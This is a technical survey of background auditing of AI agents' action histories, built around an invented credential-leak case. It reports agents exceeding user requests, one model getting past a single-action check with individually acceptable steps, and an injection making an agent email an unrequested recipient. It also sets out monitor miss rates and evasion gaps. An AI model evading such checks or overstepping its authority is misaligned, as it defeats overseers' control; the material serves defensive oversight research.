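# Background auditing of AI agent trajectories, with repair required before the next high-risk step

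## Why an agent's history has to be checked as well as its next action

Background auditing is a proposed way to supervise AI agents. While an agent works, a separate program reads the record of its actions so far and evaluates them together. If the program finds a fault, the agent may not take any high-risk action until someone repairs it. The usual safeguard is an approval gate, which *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes as software that sorts each proposed action by risk and pauses the risky ones for a person to accept or reject. Because the gate checks one action at a time, it can miss harm caused by a series of actions that each look acceptable.

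### Agents, steps and trajectories

In an AI agent of this kind, a large language model (LLM) chooses the actions needed to complete a task and their order. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing requests to tools, such as a shell command, a database query or an email. Other software carries out each request and returns the result, which becomes part of the text the model uses to write its next request. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, that such actions can have irreversible effects, including misconfigured deployments and unauthorised payments.

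A step is one action together with the result it returns. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which presents a family of models for judging agent behaviour, writes this as tᵢ = (aᵢ, oᵢ), where aᵢ is the action and oᵢ is the resulting observation. A trajectory is the ordered record of the steps in one run, (t₁, …, tₙ), along with the instructions and observations behind them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey such records in *From Agent Traces to Trust*. They note that a record can also hold retrieved documents, reads and writes to the agent's memory, and messages between agents, and they warn that its parts deserve different degrees of trust. Software can log directly that a tool ran and what it returned, but the influence of one step on another usually has to be inferred, and an agent's stated reason for an action is only a self-report. An audit that follows a secret from a file to an outgoing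 message therefore has to reconstruct some of the path.

### A coding agent with a misplaced credential

In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent to add a feature to an open-source library, adapt its production database, and publish a release. The agent takes 60 steps, five of which matter. Three of those five are plainly high-risk, meaning that their effects are serious and hard to reverse, or reach outside the agent's workspace.

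| Step | Action | How the action looks alone | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Copies a live credential into a configuration file | An edit inside the agent's workspace | No |
| 15 | Syncs the branch to an internal mirror shared with a contractor | A routine copy to a company server | Easy to miss |
| 20 | Proposes a push to a public repository | A publication that the task calls for | Yes |
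| 40 | Changes the production database | A change that the task calls for | Yes |
| 60 | Publishes the release | The end of the task | Yes |

The command at step 12 names two files and does not contain the credential. Developers routinely put credentials in local configuration files so that their tests can reach a service, and deleting one line undoes the edit. There is no good reason to block this action when it is checked on its own.

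Step 15 syncs the branch to a mirror on a company server, which also happens many times a day. This sync is a disclosure because the branch includes the file written at step 12 and the mirror's access list includes a contractor, but neither fact appears in the step itself. Strictly, the sync should have been labeled high-risk because its effects reach outside the workspace, but a rule that sorts destinations into internal and external addresses would miss it. By the time the agent proposes the public push, the contractor has had access to a live credential for several steps.

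Any sensible rule would mark the push at step 20 as high-risk, but that label isn't enough to decide whether to allow it, because publishing is the agent's task. The push is wrong because step 12 wrote a live credential. If step 12 had written a placeholder instead, the same command with the same arguments would be correct, so checking the history is the only way to tell the two runs apart.

A scanner on outgoing files would probably find the credential if it were a string in a familiar format. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), whose runtime system *Cordon* holds back agents' external actions, accept that such filters catch literal leaks but consider them fragile once an agent has summarised or encoded the material. A scanner that runs only at the public push also runs too late to prevent the copy on the mirror.

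### What a check of the action alone cannot decide

Chen and colleagues put the difficulty formally. Let H be the history of a run, M a checking mechanism, and π_M(H) the part of the history that M receives as input. Suppose one history H would break a rule, another history H′ would not, and

π_M(H) = π_M(H′).

Then M cannot reliably decide which of the two actions to let through. For a gate that receives only the proposed action, π_M(H) is the push command, which is identical in the run with the live credential and the run with the placeholder. Using a more capable model in the gate does not help, because the gate needs more input to tell the two runs apart.

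*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 office workflows that end in a policy violation, each paired with a harmless workflow that ends in the same action. In one pair, an agent exports customer data, summarises it, fills in a review form for a marketing partner and submits the form. The risky version of the form combines identifying details with purchase histories, while the harmless one contains only aggregate statistics and approved fields. An LLM that received only the final action and the policy flagged 9% of the violations. It flagged 96% when it also received the earlier steps and surrounding records and was told to work out the state they had produced. Four other models flagged between 7% and 13% when given only the action and policy, and between 88% and 97% when they also worked out the state.

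Any consistent rule that reads only the action must treat both members of a pair alike, so whenever it catches a violation, it also raises a false alarm on the harmless member.

Access to the history was not enough either. A rule-based guard that received all the earlier steps but did not reconstruct the state left 92% of these violations in place, and GuardAgent, which reasons over the trajectory, left 39%.

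Much of the gap comes from the test's design. Cong and colleagues say they wrote the cases so that the last action would look innocent. Their study of four weeks of logs from a real marketing agent is smaller but less artificial. Only 0.08 of the workflows ended in a visible violation, but residual risk, their measure of unresolved violations, was 0.61 in the audit. Judging actions against the accumulated state raised detection by 0.49 over judging each action alone. Much of this was harm that had not happened yet, such as an unsent campaign draft that had taken in restricted information. The credential likewise has done no harm yet between steps 12 and 15.

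Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 45 multi-tool workflows with a built-in risk. In their main example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and uses the summary to prepare a message to colleagues. Each call is justified, but the secret passes through all of them. Existing defences, which the researchers adapted for the comparison, intercepted 14 of the 45 violations before they took effect, while validating the composed history intercepted all 45. Here too, the researchers chose the workflows themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how often such cases occur.

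All of this can happen without an attacker. In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected trajectories in which the agent went wrong even though the instructions were benign and the tools worked as described. For example, an agent asked to reschedule a meeting doesn't confirm the recipient and sends private notes to the wrong person. They stress that an early failure can stay latent and spread through later decisions before anyone notices.

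Long runs make the problem worse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked alone for long periods and, during internal use, got around a check on single actions by taking steps that could each look acceptable. Blocking individual actions also does little for the task as a whole if the agent finds another unsafe route. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. That finding has yet to be replicated.

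### Before, during or after

Reading the agent's whole history before every action would slow the run. A task's critical path is the chain of operations that determines how long the task takes, and a check is on that path only if the agent must wait for its result. If an audit takes ten seconds, running one before each of the 60 steps adds ten minutes. Running the audits in the background adds time only when a step has to wait for a result.

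The great advantage of checking an action before it runs is that the action has not yet done any harm. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues that an agent can try again after a mistaken refusal, but some executed actions cannot be remedied. This argument assumes that the agent makes mistakes but does not game the check. It also favours checks fast enough to run before every action, which have the least time to read a long record of what the agent has already done.

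Checks made after the run can use the complete record and don't delay the agent. Dantas and colleagues consider them useful for auditing and learning but note that they cannot prevent harm during execution. In the invented case, such a check would discover the leak after step 60. By then the credential would have been public since step 20, and a release would have been built on top of it. *Look Before You Leap* adds that later checks can miss quiet damage, because a test still passes if it does not cover the part that broke.

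A background audit during the run is a compromise. It can read the whole history without slowing ordinary steps and finish early enough to affect later ones, but the agent keeps acting in the meantime. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) warns in its ethics statement that an agent may take a harmful action before a slower monitor running alongside it can intervene. If the audit covering step 12 finishes while the agent is at step 18, it is too late for the mirror but still in time for the public push. If it finishes at step 22, it is too late for both.

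A background audit with power over later actions does not fit neatly into the timing categories in the literature. Dantas and colleagues sort studies into those that verify a whole plan before execution (15 of 38), those that check each action as it comes up (8) and those that analyse the finished run (6), and leave the rest unclassified. The background audit shares features with both the second and third categories. Cong and colleagues come closer to this arrangement when they suggest auditing actions with external effects while the agent waits, and leaving lower-risk internal actions to background audits or sampling. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) instead feeds evidence about the whole trajectory into the generation of the next action, so that less depends on a separate guard.

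### The design in outline

The design examined here combines a fast check with a slow one. The fast check, a step gate, allows or blocks each proposed action before it runs. The slow check, a trajectory audit, runs in the background and evaluates the steps in the history together. The audited prefix is the steps, counted from the first, that a completed audit has covered, and the audit lag is the number of completed steps beyond it. Ordinary steps may proceed whatever the lag, but a high-risk step must wait at a barrier until the audited prefix includes every step before it. A failed audit puts the run into a hold, during which the system refuses high-risk steps. It also creates a demand for redress, the repair of effects in the world and of errors in the agent's own records. If nobody can undo an effect, redress takes the form of compensation, a new action that offsets the old one. The hold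 ends when the responsible party meets the release condition, which specifies what they must show and to whom.

In the invented case, suppose that the audited prefix ends at step 11 when the agent proposes the push. Nineteen steps are complete, so the audit lag is eight, and the push waits. The audit then covers steps 12 to 19 and connects the credential with the mirror, so the trajectory fails. Under the hold, the agent can still edit files and run tests, but it cannot push, change the database or publish the release. Deleting the file from the mirror would not remove any copy the contractor had already made, so someone has to replace the credential and make sure the old one no longer works. They also have to correct any note in which the agent recorded the branch as clean.

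The audit comes from runtime verification, in which a monitor checks the trace of a running program against a formal property, often a rule about the order of events. The repair requirement comes from long-running database transactions. Their designers could not keep everything locked until the end, so they paired completed parts with compensating actions, a pattern known as the saga.

No published work appears to test the whole combination, or even to state it in full. Some of the parts have been measured, but the claim that they would work together rests on design reasoning. *Cordon* is probably the closest work. It holds back external effects until it has validated the composed history, then releases or aborts them, but it validates at a commit point for the whole transaction rather than in the background as the agent works. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) also keeps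 irreversible effects behind a gate and compensates for reversible ones after an abort, but it is mainly concerned with faults and conflicting work. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a run as a unit that either commits or has its effects rolled back or compensated.

OpenAI internally uses a monitor that reads an agent's trajectory as it develops and can pause the session. The user then decides whether to continue, and OpenAI describes no required repair before that. It tested the monitor by replaying a small set of earlier cases and published no detection rates. Cong and colleagues computed their verdicts on recorded runs and never used them to block a live agent, and HINTBench's scope excludes blocking and recovery in live runs. The guardrail in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) requires the agent to withdraw or revise a flagged call and submit any new one to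 a fresh check, but this corrects only the proposed call and leaves the effects of earlier actions in place. Work on undoing those effects is scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

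## The fast check before each action

The step gate decides whether to allow or block each proposed action. It also decides whether the action is high-risk, because only high-risk steps wait for the background audit. The public push at step 20 showed that these are separate decisions. The agent waits for both before every action, so the gate has to make most of these decisions quickly.

### From the proposed call to a verdict

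The gate first has to intercept the call. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a gate that receives each request after the model has written it and before any tool runs. Aegis extracts the text from the request's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer.

The arguments matter because a tool's name often reveals little about what a call will do. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents that manage computer clusters, gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a service run. Setting the number to zero shuts the service down, but a list of permitted tools doesn't distinguish that call from other uses of the command.

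Fixed rules usually come next, because they take little compute and give the same answer every time. They work badly when the same value, such as an email recipient, is right for one task and wrong for another. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) includes test runs in which the user asks the agent to email a colleague called Lily. In other runs, the user only wants to delete a calendar entry, but text planted in the data leads the agent to email her. A list of approved recipients must either include Lily and let the unwanted email through, or exclude her and break the legitimate tasks. In the paper's tests, Progent, an earlier system that relies on such rules, blocked 97.7% of the hijacked runs but allowed only 69.2% of the legitimate ones.

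One remedy is to write new rules for each task. Before the agent starts, the system in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) makes a plan from the user's objective and the list of tools. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls the code flags.

Agent-Sentry instead learns from records of earlier runs. A small statistical classifier estimates the probability p that a call is malicious from 17 features, such as the call's position in the run and the share of its arguments that came from untrusted sources. Agent-Sentry allows the call if p is below 0.33 and blocks it if p is 0.66 or more. For calls in between, it checks the values in the call against a list of recipients, accounts and similar values from earlier legitimate runs. If a value is new or its source is untrusted,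 an LLM judge compares the call with the user's request.

On 5,380 recorded runs, the classifier made 96.1% of the decisions, the list 0.8% and the judge 3.1%. Together they allowed 96.4% of the legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of the hijacked ones. On a separate set of 670 runs with unfamiliar patterns of tool use, the system still blocked 90.9% of the hijacked runs but allowed only 64.4% of the legitimate ones. The classifier also depends on the agent's reports of where its values came from, which Agent-Sentry can only partly verify.

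For some calls the right answer depends on what the user wants, so the gate has to ask. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a guard model with three possible answers: execute, ask and refuse. Its input includes the task, the earlier steps, any notes on the user's preferences and the proposed action. If refusal is the most probable answer, the action does not run. Otherwise the guard computes

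q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

and runs the action if q reaches a threshold τ. An operator who raises τ sends more actions to a person. The lowest total of needless questions and missed ones came at τ = 0.78 for a password manager but at 0.38 for a ticketing system.

With τ set to 0.68 for the whole test set, Safety Sentry asked about 5.05% of the steps that should have run without a question, and it ran 4.96% of the steps that required one. On an email service that the researchers had left out of training, these rates rose to 16.5% and 7.7%. The researchers' own review of the test labels reached 92% agreement, so a difference of one or two percentage points means little.

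### Claude Code's auto mode

Sending doubtful calls to a person helps only if the person reads them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a model handles most approvals.

Many actions never reach that model. Tools that only read or search run immediately. So do file edits inside the project directory, which the user can review later through version control. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere go to a classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it.

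The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's current and earlier tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that persuasive wording cannot sway the decision. It also removes tool results, because hostile instructions usually enter through them. Putting the removed text back made the classifier worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. But without it, the classifier can't always establish where a value came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's number in a query result or made it up.

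The classifier receives more than the action alone, but that would not be enough to resolve the invented case. If the source file at step 12 had the same name in both runs, the classifier would receive the same text whether the file held a live credential or a placeholder. It also might not run at step 12, because Claude Code allows edits inside the project without it.

When the classifier runs, it begins with a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags the action, the model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic published the error rates for the filter alone and for both stages together.

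| Test set | Size | Error | Fast filter alone | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only release actions that the filter has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. The published rates imply that it released about 95% of the harmless actions the filter had flagged and about 11% of the real dangerous ones.

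The 17% is about nine of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic took these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a set of proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the side effects of every version it tried outweighed the benefit.

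False alarms are less disruptive because a single block does not end the run. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a run that sent 60 harmless actions to the classifier would have about a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed, or ends the run if there is no user to ask.

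Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026. In an update on 22 October, Anthropic said that most of its Claude apps would follow the next week.

The main evidence for the change was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor replaced one permission request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped six that auto mode had allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

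This is good evidence that auto mode is better than habitual clicking, but weaker evidence about careful review, because the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. A clearly dangerous command is also easier to judge than the disputed permissions behind the 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would include step 40 of the invented run.

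### How long the gate takes

Anthropic's description of auto mode gives no timings. In measurements of other gates, the delay depends mostly on whether a language model has to run. Besides the systems above, *Governed MCP* (2026) times a gate built into an operating system, *Parallax* (2026) times one that moves from rules to a classifier to an LLM, and *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) times policy checks on agents that manage cloud systems.

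| Gate | What ran | Set-up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Governed MCP* | Rules only | 64 harmless calls | 11.3 microseconds |
| *Parallax* | Rules only | 43 calls from an adversarial test | Under 1 ms |
| Aegis, as Nian and colleagues report | Text scan and policies, with a network round trip | 1,000 consecutive calls | Median 8.3 ms |
| *Sovereign Agentic Loops* | Policy and consistency checks | 10,000 simulated traces | Median 12.4 ms |
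| *Governed MCP* | Rules and a model with 7 billion parameters | One call at a time | About 358 ms |
| Sequeira and colleagues' Agent-Sentry | LLM judge | Two 96 GB graphics processors | Mean 1.2 s per judge call |
| Chen and colleagues' Safety Sentry | Guard model with 4 billion parameters | 277 steps, one A40 graphics processor | 1.57 s per step |
| *Parallax* | LLM evaluator | 73 calls to an outside service | Median 2.1 s |

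The hardware and tasks differ too much for a ranking, but the gap between rules and models is too large to be explained by differences in set-up. *Parallax* also has a small classifier, which took a median of 1.9 seconds. Most of that was start-up overhead, and such classifiers normally need 10 to 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

Aegis takes at most 23.1 milliseconds on 99% of calls. In its test, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, the researchers chose the attacks by hand, and even blocking all 48 attacks in a random sample would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%.

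Agent-Sentry's headline figure needs some unpacking. A run in its test set contains two calls on average that change something, and the judge takes 1.2 seconds for each call it examines. Calling the judge every time would therefore add 2.40 seconds to a run. Calling it for only 3.1% of decisions gives

0.031 × 2 × 1.2 s ≈ 0.07 s,

which matches the reported average of 0.073 seconds. Hardly any run experiences that delay, because most calls wait a few milliseconds and a call that reaches the judge waits more than a second. The average also depends on how familiar the work is. In shopping tasks the judge handled 15% of decisions. When the researchers replaced the trained classifier with simpler rules, the judge handled 31% overall, which would raise the average to about 0.74 seconds.

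Safety Sentry has no such shortcut, since its guard model runs at every step. In its test, the agent alone took 3.75 seconds per step, and the guard made each step about 42% longer. LlamaGuard, an older guard model, took only 0.15 seconds on the same hardware, but it returns little more than the word "safe" or "unsafe". Safety Sentry also writes a reason and, when necessary, a question for the user.

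*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that leaving low-stakes calls unchecked or reusing old decisions to save time can open gaps if nobody re-examines the context. It proposes a fast path for calls known to be safe and a slow one for new or riskier calls, but treats the rule for choosing between them as an open research problem.

### What makes a step high-risk

The design faces the same problem when it decides which steps must wait for an audit. With S for effects that are serious, I for effects that are hard to reverse and R for effects that reach outside the agent's workspace, the definition of a high-risk step is

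high-risk = (S and I) or R.

A push to a public repository qualifies because of its reach alone, while a local edit that the user can undo does not, even if it is a mistake. This definition comes from the design, not from any one published system, but existing systems offer ways to assess its parts.

Reversibility depends partly on how an action runs. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) describes a runtime (the software that carries out an agent's requests) that holds some writes in a buffer, then commits or discards them. A write counts as reversible only if it goes through this buffer. An email, a payment or a change to a remote store that the runtime cannot restore by itself counts as irreversible. The runtime can therefore classify a command by the route it takes, without predicting what the command will do. Metere supports this design by reasoning and only sketches an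 evaluation.

A simpler test is whether a step changes anything. *SABER* (2025), a safeguard for LLM agents, calls steps that change the environment "mutating" and asks the user to confirm each one. In customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer, only 14% to 18% of steps were mutating, so the user had to confirm about one step in six.

The researchers compared the number of mutating actions in each run with the number in a successful one. Each extra or missing action was associated with 55% to 92% lower odds of success in the airline tasks and 87% to 96% lower odds in the retail tasks. Differences in the number of information-gathering steps had much less effect. Part of this result follows from the test's design, because a run that cancels one booking too many has almost by definition failed. The study measured task failure, which is not the same as harm.

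"Mutating" is both too broad and too narrow as a test for high-risk steps. It covers every edit to a scratch file but leaves out read-only queries to an outside service, which still disclose their contents to that service.

Judging reach requires someone to set a boundary. By default, auto mode treats only the agent's working repository as trusted, and an organisation can add its own code hosts, storage and internal services. After tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, including whether a repository is public. The classifier's miss rate on those tests fell from 12% to 7%. The test cases were synthetic, so the improvement may be smaller in ordinary work.

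Anthropic has graded harm in past sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. A reversible action in the local workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. A gate could apply a similar scale before an action runs, but it would have to predict the effects instead of reading about them afterwards.

Authority, meaning whether the user has permitted the action, mainly affects whether the step may run. A public push is just as hard to take back when the user has permitted it. Authority can also affect the step's class, because an agent can do more damage when it acts on other people's property. Deleting a branch is routine if the agent has just created it, but could destroy work if the branch belongs to a colleague. Auto mode's default rules therefore block changes to shared resources that the agent did not create.

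Someone or something then has to apply these tests to each call. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, present VeriSafe Agent, a system for agents that operate phone apps. The app's developers mark the events that matter, such as choosing a restaurant or submitting a reservation. VeriSafe Agent translates the user's request into logical rules, for example

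restaurant is R, and time is before 19:00, and a table is available → reserve.

Each marked event triggers a soft check. If the event does not fit the rules, the agent receives a warning but can repeat the action and proceed, since a wrong value may only be temporary. A critical action, such as making the reservation, cannot run unless every condition holds.

The researchers tested this on 300 instructions, half of them altered so that they no longer matched the recorded actions. The system judged up to 98.3% of them correctly. It needs an LLM only to translate the request, so the time it adds hardly grows with the length of the task.

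The weak point is that the agent itself labels which actions are critical. If it left the label off a reservation, that action would get only the soft check. *SABER* uses a separate model to classify actions, and Metere's runtime classifies them by the route a call takes, so neither relies on the agent's own judgement.

### When the class is wrong

If the gate rates a harmless step as high-risk, the run loses some time while the step waits for an audit. Rating a harmful step as low-risk is much worse, because the step skips the barrier and runs however far behind the audit is. It runs even during a hold, which stops only high-risk steps.

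For example, step 15 of the invented run syncs the branch to the mirror. If the step were classed correctly, the sync would wait until an audit had covered steps 1 to 14, including the credential at step 12. A rule that treats every company address as internal lets the sync run at once. If the agent syncs the branch again after the audit has failed, the same rule lets that sync bypass the hold.

Auto mode could make the same mistake. It exempts pushes to the session's working branch, and the company might well have listed the mirror as a trusted service. A check on whether the destination is public would correctly return "private", but would not show that a contractor can read the mirror. The gate would need the mirror's access list to classify this step properly.

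Users introduce such errors too. By June 2026, almost half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that always allowed certain shell commands. Many of these rules allowed a program such as Python, which can run any code, so they effectively marked every action as harmless. Auto mode ignores rules this broad.

How often gates rate a high-risk step too low is largely unmeasured. The nearest figure is Safety Sentry's rate of steps that ran when it should have asked. If a gate misses each high-risk step with probability m, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k such steps escapes the barrier is

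1 − (1 − m)ᵏ.

The invented run has four high-risk steps, counting the sync. At Safety Sentry's error rate of 4.96%, the chance of at least one error across the four would be about 18%, and at its 7.7% rate on the unfamiliar email service, about 27%. These numbers only illustrate the scale, since a step that calls for a question is not always high-risk. Errors of this kind also tend to repeat, because a faulty rule about company addresses fails at every sync.

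If the gate rated more steps as high-risk, it would miss fewer dangerous ones, but the agent would have to wait more often. Metere's rule would have classified the sync as irreversible, because the mirror is a remote store that the runtime cannot restore alone. If every mutating step had to wait, a 60-step run would have 8 to 11 waits instead of four, based on the proportions in *SABER*, and a coding agent that edits files constantly would probably have many more. A compromise with fewer waits is to rate a step as high-risk whenever the gate cannot establish who has access to its destination. That would have delayed the sync at step 15 without holding up ordinary edits.

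## How a whole-trajectory audit works and how accurate it is

If the gate allows steps 12 and 15 of the invented run, the trajectory audit has to detect the leaked credential from the record. Researchers have built auditors in three main forms: a logical rule checked against the sequence of steps, a language model that reads the record, and a small network that reads a language model's internal activity. Many published tests use finished runs, but a background audit receives only part of a run.

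### What the audit reads and what it reports

An audit needs the task, the agent's permissions, and every step with its result. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, write the input to their safety monitor as

x = (u, P, H, a),

where u is the task, P the access policy, H a limited view of the earlier steps and a the action the agent proposes next. Their monitor runs before each action, while a background audit works mainly from the first three. The limit on H matters. If the view had dropped step 12 of the invented run, the push at step 20 would look correct.

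If an auditor lacks any one input, it cannot detect some kind of fault. Wang and colleagues sort the faults in their HINTBench benchmark by five questions, and an auditor needs different information to answer each one.

| Question | What the auditor needs | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user authorise the action? | The user's instructions | The agent books a hotel when asked only to compare several |
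| Can the system support it? | Tool definitions and permissions | The agent tries to edit a document with read-only access |
| Do the agent's facts match the evidence? | Tool results | A tool returns a price of $120 and the agent reports $90 |
| Did the required checks come first? | Procedures and the order of steps | The agent sends a transfer without confirming the recipient |
| Does the agent know what has happened so far? | The status of each call | An email fails and the agent reports it as sent |

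Even a complete log may not be enough for the audit. Like the gate, the auditor also needs the mirror's access list, which it has to receive separately or look up.

The audit must return a verdict, the first faulty step, a reason and the evidence. For the invented run, the verdict would be "fail" and the first faulty step would be 12. The reason would be that the agent wrote a live credential to a branch that it later shared. The evidence would be the contents of the source file, the edit at step 12, the sync at step 15 and the access list. If the audit returned only the word "unsafe", whoever had to repair the damage would need to search all 19 steps again.

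Existing auditors return different parts of this. The model in *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives a verdict and identifies the first faulty step. The model in *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) audits teams of agents, so it also names the agent responsible and gives a brief reason. Gu and colleagues' monitor fills in ten fields, one of which cites the earliest record that supports the decision. The early-warning system in *TRACES* (Li, Li et al., 2026) returns a risk score for the run so far and does not name a step.

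Researchers also define the "first faulty step" differently. For Liu and colleagues, it is the first step at which something goes wrong, which is step 12 in the invented run. For Zhang and colleagues, it is the earliest step whose correction would have turned a failed task into a successful one. If the invented run ends with a working release, the task has succeeded, so the run may contain no faulty step by Zhang and colleagues' definition.

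Gu and colleagues mark three points in each unsafe run: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. These are steps 12, 15 and 15 for the contractor's copy, and steps 12, 20 and 20 for the public leak.

### A temporal rule over the trace

The simplest auditor checks a rule about the order of events. In the invented run, the rule could allow the agent to push to a public repository only if no step has ever written a secret to it. A looser version also allows the push if no step has written a secret since a secret was last removed.

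Past-time temporal logic can express both versions. It adds operators about earlier steps to ordinary logic, and two of them are enough here:

- H φ ("historically φ") is true if φ has held at every step so far.
- φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true if ψ held at some step so far and φ has held at every step after it.

Let p mean that a step pushes to a public repository, w that it writes a secret to the repository, and r that it removes all secrets from the repository. The strict rule is

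p → H ¬w,

and the forgiving rule is

p → (H ¬w ∨ (¬w S r)).

At step 20, p is true. H ¬w is false because w was true at step 12, and ¬w S r is false because no step has removed the credential. The push therefore breaks both rules.

Suppose the agent removes the credential at step 18. The forgiving rule then allows the push at step 20, because ¬w S r is true, since r held at step 18 and no later step wrote a secret. The strict rule still forbids the push, because no repair can change what happened at step 12. A design that lifts a hold after repair therefore cannot use the strict rule.

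The monitor doesn't have to reread the run to check the forgiving rule. It can keep a single true-or-false value c, which records whether the repository is clean, and update it after each step:

cₜ = rₜ ∨ (¬wₜ ∧ cₜ₋₁), with c₀ = true.

This assumes that no step both writes and removes a secret. A push is allowed only when c is true.

| Step | Event | c in the invented run | c with a removal at step 18 |
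|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Ordinary work | True | True |
| 12 | Writes the credential | False | False |
| 13–17 | Ordinary work and the sync | False | False |
| 18 | Ordinary work, or the removal | False | True |
| 19 | Ordinary work | False | True |
| 20 | Proposes the public push | False: push forbidden | True: push allowed |

The update takes so little compute that the step gate could do it. Deciding whether w, r and p are true is the slow part, so it belongs in the background. To label step 12, for example, a scanner has to open the source file and recognise the live credential in it.

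In Git, the version control system that most developers use, deleting a file in a new commit should not make r true, because the old version stays in the branch's history and a push can publish that history too. Even complete removal from the branch would leave the copy on the mirror, so the forgiving rule would allow the public push while the contractor still had a working credential. A second rule has to cover the mirror, for example by forbidding any copy to a destination with outside readers while c is false. Step 15 would have broken that rule.

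A logical rule gives the right verdict if someone has written one for the case and its labels are correct. But one wrong label can persist for the rest of the run. If the scanner misses the credential at step 12, c stays true and every later push passes. A language model that rereads the record at each audit can still catch the credential later.

Li and colleagues object that hand-defined events scale poorly to agents with open-ended tasks. They compared their system with ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from policy documents, turns them into checkable constraints and combines them with probabilities. ShieldAgent is more elaborate than a single temporal rule, but it also depends on written policy. It caught 91.5% of the unsafe runs on one benchmark and 56.4% on another. Li and colleagues note that moving it to a new domain may require new policy documents, rules and checking code.

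One advantage of past-time rules for a background audit is that their verdict is as definite in the middle of a run as at the end, because the verdict at step 20 depends only on steps 1 to 20. An agent cannot break a rule about the future, such as "the agent eventually removes every secret it writes", until the run is over.

### A language model that reads the record

A language model can look for faults that nobody has written a rule for, but it can also miss obvious ones or report faults in a sound run. To train and test language models as auditors, researchers need many runs in which they know exactly where the fault is.

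Liu and colleagues built their dataset from successful runs in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. They altered one step in each run and had a language model continue from there. This produced 31,742 faulty runs, which bring the dataset to 63,484 runs when paired with their originals. The faults include errors that make the task fail, needless repetition, and carrying on when the task is finished or impossible. In a sample of 500, human reviewers agreed with the recorded location of the fault 94.5% of the time.

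They then trained TrajAD, a 4-billion-parameter model, on these runs, holding back 10% for testing. They measured detection by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that are faulty) with recall (the share of faulty runs that get flagged). They calculated F1 separately for normal and faulty runs and averaged the two. TrajAD scored 81.8, and the best of four models without this training scored 70.4.

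The difference was much larger for locating the fault. TrajAD named the right step and described the fault in 53.8% of cases, while no untrained model scored above 9.1%. The description only had to loosely resemble the correct one. Liu and colleagues required a description because models had scored about 71.5% in preliminary tests, often by guessing the right step without identifying what was wrong with it.

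These baselines are weak (the largest has 8 billion parameters), so they show that a small model needs training for this work, but not that a leading model would fail at it. TrajAD also locates faults less accurately in kinds of task it wasn't trained on. When the researchers left the simulated physical tasks out of training, TrajAD detected faults in those tasks about as well as before, but its accuracy at locating them exactly fell from 52.5% to 38.3%.

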